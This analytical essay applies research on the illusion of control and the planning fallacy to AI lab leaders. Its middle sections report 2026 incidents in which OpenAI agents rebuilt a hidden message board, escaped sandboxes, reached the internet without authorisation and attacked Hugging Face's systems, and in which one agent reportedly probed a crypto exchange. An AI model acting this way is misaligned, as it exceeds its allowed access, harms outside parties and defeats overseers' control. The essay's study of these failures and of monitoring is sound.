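In the best-known study, office workers paid $1 each for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose a card and gave each of the other 26 a card matched to somebody else's choice. Just before the draw, she asked what they would sell their tickets for. The average price was $8.67 among those who had chosen and $1.96 among those who had not.

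In another study, Langer told some participants their three lottery numbers over several days and told others all three at once. She then let them swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with an obviously higher chance of winning. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second. The illusion can therefore lead people to turn down a safer option to keep one they feel involved with.

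But asking a high price for a ticket doesn't prove that someone expects it to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students either a lottery ticket or a pen, then offered them a small payment to swap it for another of the same kind. Over 90% of those with pens agreed, but fewer than half of those with tickets did. Control conditions ruled out the possibility that students overrated their own ticket's chances. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that the students were avoiding regret, since someone who swaps a ticket may later learn that they gave away the winner.

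Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the illusion. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) describes four experiments from 1995 that tried to replicate Langer's findings, and concludes that the effect is less robust than she implied. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 10,000 participants. When people guessed dice numbers or picked from trays of identical-looking chocolates, having a choice made almost no difference to their confidence. In later experiments, which hid a prize in one of several boxes, a minority thought the box they chose was likelier to contain it, but they had favoured that box before choosing it.

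Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself has very little effect, but they point out that real lottery players often choose family birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6. Mistaken beliefs about chance guide these choices. So the illusion of control may be real in some people and situations, even though Langer's explanation of how it arises looks weak.

### When people overrate or underrate their control

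In experiments where people have to learn whether their actions affect an outcome, those who act often and usually get a good outcome tend to see a connection that isn't there. An early run of successes can create a similar illusion. Instructions that encourage analytical thinking reduce the illusion, according to Clark and Wohl.

Staff at an AI lab also act often and usually see good outcomes, since they adjust their models constantly and nearly all training runs end without serious harm. Some of these adjustments work, but the absence of disaster would be poor evidence of control if disaster were unlikely anyway.

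Most of the classic experiments gave participants no control at all, so participants could err only by overestimating it. *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) varied how much control people had. Participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot.

Uncertainty can lead people to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot, much as it does with quiz scores in Moore and Healy's theory. Suppose people start by assuming they have 50% control over an outcome, and experience moves them only halfway to the truth. Someone with no control will estimate 25%, while someone with 90% control will estimate 70%. We therefore can't tell whether lab leaders overestimate their control without some idea of how much they have.

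### Managers who reject the odds

March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) draws on interviews and surveys of business executives, who distinguished sharply between gambling and taking risks. They saw the odds in gambling as fixed, but when taking a risk they expected to reduce the danger through skill and information. Many did not accept that the initial odds were the ones they would face.

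Managers' belief that they can control risk is often sensible. A manager who launches a product can test it first, fix what customers dislike and withdraw it if sales are poor. But March and Shapira also suggested that companies reinforce this belief by promoting people whose past risks turned out well. People also tend to call a bold decision risk-taking if it succeeds and gambling if it fails, which makes it hard to see a failure as evidence against the idea that good managers control their risks.

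Two studies connect belief in control to how people judge new ventures. Simon, Houghton and Aquino (2000) gave 191 business students a case about starting a venture. Students who believed more strongly that they could control the results saw the venture as less risky, and those who saw less risk were more willing to start it. Overconfidence, measured separately, did not predict perceived risk. Keh, Foo and Lim (2002) gave a similar case to 77 founders in Singapore and found that those with a stronger belief in their control judged the opportunity more favourably.

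Neither study establishes that the beliefs were wrong. The researchers asked people how far they could predict or influence a venture's results, and more capable founders should give higher answers. The results are correlations, but they suggest that beliefs about control are more closely related to how people judge risk than general overconfidence is. This evidence is therefore more relevant to AI than most of the evidence on founders, which concerns a firm's chances of success.

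### Critch's warning about developers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the illusion of control to AI developers in a list of biases he drafted in 2018 and published later. He was concerned that developers might fail to recognise that they had built a system so capable that people could not collectively stop it once it was deployed. Without a mature science for assessing the system, they would have to rely on their intuitive reading of experiments, and an inflated sense of control could lead them to think they could still correct it.

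Critch listed other biases that could make the mistake worse. Teams often put more effort into a failing approach because they have already invested in it, and software teams seem especially prone to this. People come to like things they encounter repeatedly, so developers might trust a model because they have worked with it for months. Optimism bias could lead them to think their own system is safer than others. People are also insensitive to scale, which could distort their estimates in either direction.

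Critch's argument is plausible, but it infers how developers behave from experiments on other people. Critch said he had chosen biases that had replicated well, and for the illusion of control he relied on a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments. Later experiments by Klusowski and colleagues weaken that support. Critch's point about missing science is stronger because it doesn't depend on a universal bias. Without a reliable way to measure how controllable a system is, developers could make large errors even if they had no tendency to overestimate their control.

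### Amodei's case against the dice

Dario Amodei holds nearly the same view of AI that March and Shapira's managers held of business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can examine what happens inside them, which safeguards they use, and whether they are willing to hold a model back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that no one can reduce the risk to zero, but that the right choices can make it "very small".

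Clark and Wohl note that poker players and stock traders tend to overrate their skill, even though skill does affect their results. Likewise, AI developers' belief that they can control the hazard is an illusion only to the extent that it exceeds the control they have.

There is good evidence that AI lab leaders have some control over the hazard. In a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into other computer systems in July 2026, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The way a developer runs a model can therefore greatly change how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached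 their main outside target.

A leader can be right that a safeguard works and still overrate the protection it provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the chance of serious misbehaviour in a training run from 10% to 0.1%, and that a leader believes it covers every run. If it covers only 95% of them, the average chance across all runs is about 0.6%, six times what the leader thinks. Most of that remaining risk comes from the 5% of runs the safeguard doesn't cover.

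Amodei's claim also concerns the choices of everyone who builds and governs AI, and no single chief executive makes all of those. No one yet knows what all the right choices are, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. (Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) Amodei could still be right that good choices would make the risk very small, even if his staff can't yet say how to make all of them.

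### The escapes of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI allow a rough comparison between how much control the lab thought it had and how much it actually had. Both involved agents (AI models that carry out tasks using software tools) and sandboxes (isolated computer environments meant to keep those agents away from the outside world).

In May and June 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. Staff rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. Within days, agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test had restored their message board and were searching other companies' computers for answers. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.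 An investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI kept partial control because it could still identify the model responsible and restrict its access, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time. After an alert on July 19, staff began shutting down the tests. The company then paused some training for two weeks and announced new controls on August 18.

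On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since introducing the August controls. There may have been others, because the research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

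OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company meant to keep the pause until it had confirmed the gap was closed and searched the system for other weaknesses.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic misjudged its controls. Its models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, although in that case staff had accidentally given them internet access (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged this and argued that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

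### What OpenAI said before and after

OpenAI had not claimed complete control before July. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development as well as at release, but only for models that reached its "Critical" level of capability. For less capable models, the formal requirement applied to deployment. This suggests OpenAI thought it could manage such models while they stayed inside the company. The agents that led the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

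The company also knew that its tests could miss problems. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which says the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that existing evaluations had not caught.

OpenAI's leaders were less confident after the attack. Greg Brockman, its president, said companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face...* He also described engineers struggling to monitor and control the models, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*. In early September, Sam Altman said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).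 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

These remarks are too general to score. The August announcement is more useful because it made a specific claim about control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had designed its new network controls so that a single compromise would not by itself give an agent unauthorised internet access. About a month later, one gap in the restrictions was enough to give an agent that access.

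OpenAI had written a safety case for the September run, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The incident showed that this assumption was false.

In fairness, OpenAI was still introducing the new controls in August and had kept many workloads on hold until they met the new standard. The September incident was also much smaller than the one in July. The company's control over its models may have improved in between, although it was still weaker than the safety case assumed.

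### Whether changing one's mind counts against the bias

After July, OpenAI's leaders lowered their estimate of how much control they had. The change is partly evidence that they respond to facts and partly an admission that they had been overconfident, because an estimate can turn out to be too high without having been unreasonable.

Suppose a leader is 90% sure that a sandbox is sound. A sound sandbox has a 1% chance of letting an agent escape in a given month, and a flawed one has a 40% chance. The leader should put the chance of an escape that month at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If one happens, the probability that the sandbox was sound falls from 90% to 0.9 / 4.9, or about 18%. Despite this large drop, the original 90% estimate was accurate if nine out of ten such sandboxes are sound.

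A series of revisions in the same direction would be more revealing. People with accurate beliefs get good surprises as well as bad ones, so their revisions should average zero. If the leader in the example repaired the sandbox after each escape and went back to being 90% sure, the chance of escapes in both of two given months would be about 1 in 400. After two escapes, we should suspect that 90% was too high. We can't do this calculation for OpenAI because its August announcement gave no probability that the new controls would fail. We would also need to count the months and training runs in which nothing escaped, since failures attract more attention than uneventful tests.

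By July, people at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, so resuming testing showed more confidence than the company's own observations justified. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, but the leaders who handled the problem in early July had not understood them. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than the illusion of control that Langer studied, in which people have the relevant facts and still misjudge their influence.

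The September error is harder to excuse this way because everyone involved knew about the July incident. OpenAI had tested its defences and added monitoring, but it still relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. But an honest engineering mistake would look the same from outside as an inflated sense of control, and two incidents at one company are too few to tell them apart.

OpenAI's response counts against a form of the bias that persists despite warnings. Åstebro's inventors often kept working after an expert told them to stop, whereas OpenAI twice paused training and accepted delays to its research. In August it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company ended internet access during frontier training in October.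 These decisions are better evidence of a change of mind than the leaders' interviews because they required the company to give something up.

None of this refutes Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risk very small. After any accident, he could say that the developers had made the wrong choices, and he would have a good case about July. But then no failure could count against the claim, which is also the weakness of the managers' distinction between risk-taking and gambling. To make the claim testable, a lab would have to specify the right choices in advance, follow them, and state how often it still expected its controls to fail.

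## Base rates and lab leaders' record as forecasters

A lab can estimate how often its safeguards will fail from the details of its own plan or from how similar plans have turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers strongly prefer the first approach, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases.

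### The inside and outside views

The standard example comes from Daniel Kahneman's work. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. Yet a few minutes earlier, his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

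The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke but still defends the outside view. A plan lists the steps that have to go right but leaves out the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic disputes that nobody can foresee. The records of past projects include the delays such events caused.

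Kahneman recommends starting from the average of past cases and then adjusting for what we know about the present one. Suppose the average is 8.5 years, the team plans to finish in two, and we give the plan a weight of 0.2 (an invented figure). The forecast is then 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years if the team finishes, with about a 40% chance that it never does.

### How far plans overrun

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted for the case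 where everything went as badly as it could.

These predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did. Someone who knew the usual error could have added three weeks to each prediction and been fairly accurate. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the prediction. Otherwise, they tended to blame earlier delays on unusual outside events. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it, so outsiders who doubt an AI lab's timetable could also be wrong.

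Professional planners make similar errors. Flyvbjerg (2014) reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that nine in ten megaprojects, which typically cost at least $1 billion, go over budget. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast, and demand for them is 51.4% lower than forecast. Overruns have not shrunk in 70 years of data. The Economist (2023) reports that, of more than 16,000 projects Flyvbjerg counted, only 8.5% met their original estimates of both cost and time.

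For software, the average overrun can be misleading. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and found that overruns follow a power law, which makes extreme cases much more common than a bell curve would. Suppose that 10% of projects go more than 50% over budget. On a bell curve centred on zero, about 0.5% would go more than 100% over, and practically none more than 500%. Under a power law in which doubling the overrun halves the share of projects that exceed it, the figures would be 5% and 1%.

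Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. An AI lab's safeguards can also depend on one another. In September 2026, a single gap in OpenAI's network restrictions undermined the safety case for a whole training run.

A project's backers may give a low estimate to get it approved, so some overruns are not errors of judgment. Not every organisation has the problem, either. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes one set of projects with almost no cost overruns and only small time overruns.

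### Which past cases resemble a frontier lab

Kahneman's defence of the outside view applies only "if the reference class is properly chosen", and it is hard to choose one for a frontier AI lab. The survival rates of start-ups, an obvious choice, are evidence only about whether the company will succeed.

Large engineering projects are more relevant to a lab's timetable. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The table shows when that work would finish if it ran as late as three kinds of earlier project. The figure for dams comes from Flyvbjerg's preliminary results, and the figure for nuclear plants comes from his later book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

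| Comparison | Time taken relative to plan | Length of a four-year plan | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own plan | 1 | 4 years | Mid-2027 |
| Dams | 1.45 | 5.8 years | Spring 2029 |
| Nuclear power plants | 1.65 | 6.6 years | Early 2030 |
| Kahneman's curriculum team | About 4 | 16 years | 2039 |

Even 2039 may be too early, because about 40% of the curriculum teams never finished. Dam builders also know how to build a dam before they start, whereas nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. Plants that use a new process may be a better comparison. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) uses data on 44 plants to study why estimates for such projects go wrong. Even then, a company that builds a chemical plant has usually seen the reaction work in a laboratory. On the other hand, AI may speed up alignment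 research in a way that nothing has sped up dam building.

Hazardous technologies are the natural comparison for the risk to the world. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and says the most powerful ones may soon be more like nuclear materials that could be used in weapons. These comparisons have very different implications. Flying became safe partly because investigators learned from decades of crashes, but we couldn't learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

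No technology has yet destroyed civilisation, but the risk this implies depends on which technologies we count. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has happened *k* times in *n* cases as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If we count ten technologies that experts once feared could end civilisation, the estimate for the next one is 1 in 12, or about 8%. If we count 1,000 major inventions, it is about 0.1%. We can't determine from the historical record which group AI belongs in. The record is also biased, because we could only compile it if no earlier technology had wiped us out.

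The record of earlier predictions about AI is the best guide to how far to trust forecasts of what it will be able to do. Many predictions expected advances far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Recent forecasts have a more mixed record. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, concludes that most of the forecasts it evaluated for 2025 overestimated progress, though it notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress. In *Planned Obsolescence*, one forecaster scored their own predictions for 2025 and found they had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

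AI is unusual in some respects, which is a reason to consult several reference classes and be less certain, not to rely on the plan alone. Lab leaders might object that AI is too unusual for any such comparison, but project managers often feel this way about their own work, and *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that those who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse. We can also look at how an individual leader's own forecasts have turned out.

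### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

Selective quotation could easily make any leader look brilliant or foolish, so the table below includes every forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* that came from the head of a company with a frontier lab and whose deadline had passed by 5 December 2026. The review quotes only the first half of a prediction by Dario Amodei, so the table adds the second half. It also adds a goal that Sam Altman announced, because the review had no expired forecast from OpenAI.

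| Leader and date | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Wrong: about 50% at Anthropic a month later |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Nearly right: over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
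| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | October 2026 | Probably right |
| Altman, October 2025 | "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Unclear |

The rule leaves out forecasts that are still open, because a forecast can come true before its deadline but can't fail until the deadline passes. For example, OpenAI's 2025 prediction that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 has already come true by a wide margin. Counting it while leaving out open forecasts that may yet fail would favour hits. The selection is still imperfect, because Amodei's prediction was chosen for the review after its outcome was known, and may have been chosen because it was a conspicuous miss.

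Elon Musk's record is the weakest of the four. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". His confidence rose from "probably" to "for sure" even as he moved the date back a year, to the end of 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was predicting how Meta would build its own AI. He was probably right, since Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. But that was a general remark by a competitor and not a figure for Meta.

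Altman's goal of building an AI research intern is hard to score because there is no agreed test for one. The announcement, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, also set a company goal more than it made a forecast, and Altman said at the time that OpenAI might fail. By mid-2026 AI could do much of what a human intern does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, though it was still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Reasonable people could disagree about whether OpenAI met the goal.

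### How wrong Amodei was about code

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records the live event where Amodei made his prediction. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months later, interpreted the prediction charitably by considering only Anthropic. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. A few teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide figure might have been near 90% if it included all useful throwaway scripts.

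Amodei nevertheless said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Later figures varied. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic put the figure for May at more than 80% of merged code.

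Still, Amodei was much closer than someone who expected little to change. In early 2025 AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. If that figure was 3%, a forecast of no change would have been 47 percentage points too low by October, while Amodei's 90% was 40 points too high. By May 2026 the forecast of no change would have been at least 77 points too low, while "essentially all" was off by less than 20. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post by a writer who had saved the prediction to mock a year later, concluded that Amodei had been wrong only because his remarks were too simple.

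The forecast did badly on timing. If AI's share of merged code reached 90% no earlier than May 2026, it took at least 14 months instead of the predicted six, a proportionally larger overrun than the average nuclear plant's. But a forecast that was eight months early would have been more useful to someone preparing for the change than one that did not predict it at all.

Other bold forecasts from Anthropic have done better. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, one of its researchers, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. According to Anthropic, a model released in early 2026 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. Amodei also says that he and his colleagues predicted in 2019 that within five years language models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code. This is his own retrospective account, and people remember their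 successes more readily than their failures. But he and his cofounders were right that larger models would keep improving, and they staked their careers on it.

Anthropic's most important capability forecast is still unresolved. In 2025 the company said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this very unlikely. Amodei has been less definite than his company. In March 2025 he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would reach roughly this level in two to four years, and in June 2026 he thought it likely if current trends continued for another year or two. These statements roughly agree, so he does not seem to have pushed his forecast back as Musk did.

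### Plans and promises about safety

OpenAI's four-year alignment plan runs until July 2027, so it is too early to call it a failed forecast, but it has already failed as a plan. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. More than two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that alignment was still unsolved.

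OpenAI had said that success was not guaranteed, and the team might have made more progress with everything the company had promised it. We therefore can't tell whether four years was a bad estimate of how hard alignment is. If Leike's account is right, OpenAI was more clearly wrong about itself, because it was less willing to put alignment ahead of its products than it had expected or claimed.

Promises to pause have also weakened. Anthropic was the first lab to publish a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In March 2025 Amodei said that, "fingers crossed", the company's commitments had held up well. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions for delaying a dangerous model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it now promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

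A later report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the grades the reviewers gave each company, but less reason to doubt that the policies changed, since the companies publish them.

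### Pressure or misjudgment

Commercial pressure explains Anthropic's change better than a mistake about the danger does. The new policy depends on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is. If the company had decided that its models were safer than it once feared, we would expect the policy to depend on evidence about the models instead. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When four rivals weaken the same kind of promise, a pressure they all face is a more plausible explanation than four separate errors about AI.

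But competition was foreseeable. A company that promises to pause is also predicting that it will still be willing to pause when doing so would hurt its business, and it can be overconfident about this even if it is right about the technology. To predict this well, a founder would need to ask how often companies in other industries have kept voluntary promises that put them at a disadvantage. Founders who rely on their own good intentions instead are neglecting the reference class. Some founders may never have expected to keep the promise, and readers can't tell from the published policies whether a pledge was a sincere mistake or partly for show.

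AI labs sometimes resist pressure. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using them. OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 after its agents escaped. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months at real commercial cost, though this was before ChatGPT, when the company had no customers to lose.

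Amodei now argues for binding rules, including a government power to block the release of dangerous models. This may be a sensible response to the weakness of voluntary promises. It could also be self-interested, because a rule for everyone puts a leading company at less of a disadvantage than restraining itself alone. Fortune noted that Anthropic was calling for an industrywide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

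### Whether good capability forecasts make safety forecasts more credible

Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve probably understands the technology, so their views on its dangers should carry some weight. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's next danger level that year, at which they could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Two months later, Anthropic released a model with the stronger safeguards for that level because it could no longer rule the danger out. This supports his judgment about when hazards will appear, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic can control them.

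Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leader is skilled at forecasting capabilities, and that skilled forecasters get 60% of their bold predictions right while others get 20% right. After one correct bold prediction, the chance that this leader is skilled rises from 50% to 75%. Suppose also that 40% of skilled capability forecasters' safety plans work, compared with 30% of others'. The chance that this leader's safety plan will work then rises only from 35% to 37.5%. These numbers are invented, and the increase would be larger if skill at forecasting capabilities were more closely related to skill at making safety plans, but there are good reasons to think it isn't.

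Capability forecasts can follow long trends, and leaders quickly learn when those forecasts are wrong. Safety forecasts have no comparable trend, and a safeguard may seem to work until a more capable model defeats it. Thousands of well-paid people are also trying to make the capability forecasts come true. Competition gives a lab that falls behind a strong reason to spend more, but it also makes a promise to slow down harder to keep. A leader could therefore have an excellent record on capabilities and a poor one on safety despite being equally careful about both.

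How leaders talk about their failed predictions also matters. Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei did not clearly admit his prediction about code was wrong than that the prediction was too bold. Anthropic's approach to safety relies partly on the public believing what it says about its models, including when the news is bad for the company.

An accurate capability forecast can be a reason to trust a safety plan less, because it may mean there is less time to carry out the plan. If AI had reached the level Anthropic predicted by early 2027, OpenAI's alignment project would have finished several months too late even if it had kept to its schedule. If the project had been delayed as much as the average nuclear plant, it would have finished about three years too late.

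## Why one AI lab after another was founded

The founders of several AI labs trusted their own safety plans more than those of existing labs. DeepMind came first, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, Elon Musk's xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024. People who had helped build OpenAI started the last three.

### OpenAI's case against Google

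In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many others that became public through a lawsuit or OpenAI's blog.

OpenAI's public announcement that December, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), did not criticise any rival. It said it would be important to have a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and that OpenAI hoped to become one. Altman and Musk were blunter in private messages that day. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he told Musk that the recruits thought DeepMind did not have "do the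 right thing" on its side. Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side, and added, "I like the odds."

Musk knew how strong the competition was, so this was not ordinary reference group neglect. In 2016 he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at 0% unless OpenAI changed dramatically. He distrusted DeepMind's intentions, describing them as a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Founders can judge their rivals' skill realistically and still overrate their own conscientiousness by comparison, much as people tend to overrate their own honesty.

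OpenAI's founders soon had similar worries about one another. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person would control artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). They feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and that Musk could too if he got the control of OpenAI he was demanding. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgment fully.

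Four months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He was both ranking OpenAI above every rival and predicting success by January 2021. "Broad strokes" is vague, but OpenAI's chief scientist was still calling alignment unsolved in 2026, so it is hard to read the forecast as having come true.

These emails are better evidence of what the founders believed than a press release, but Altman and Brockman had good reason to sound confident because they were writing to a donor. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Many of the emails also come from a dispute between competitors. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit purpose, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, as The Next Web's *Musk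 loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

### Three more labs

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei writes that they reasoned a company that built AI carefully could improve practices across the industry and so "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without it. Founders rarely state a judgment about their own company's effect this explicitly. But Amodei wrote this more than five years after the founding, while defending the company's record.

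Musk gave a different kind of reason for founding xAI. He had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but in June 2025 he said that it was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as adding that the result would most likely be good. None of these statements implies that xAI makes AI safer.

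Sutskever and his cofounders announced that safe superintelligence would be their company's only product, and said that having a single product would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Other labs, including OpenAI, which Sutskever had just left, sell products while they do safety research.

Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs race because they fear one another, and that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". This argument fits OpenAI's early emails better than it fits Musk's explanation of xAI.

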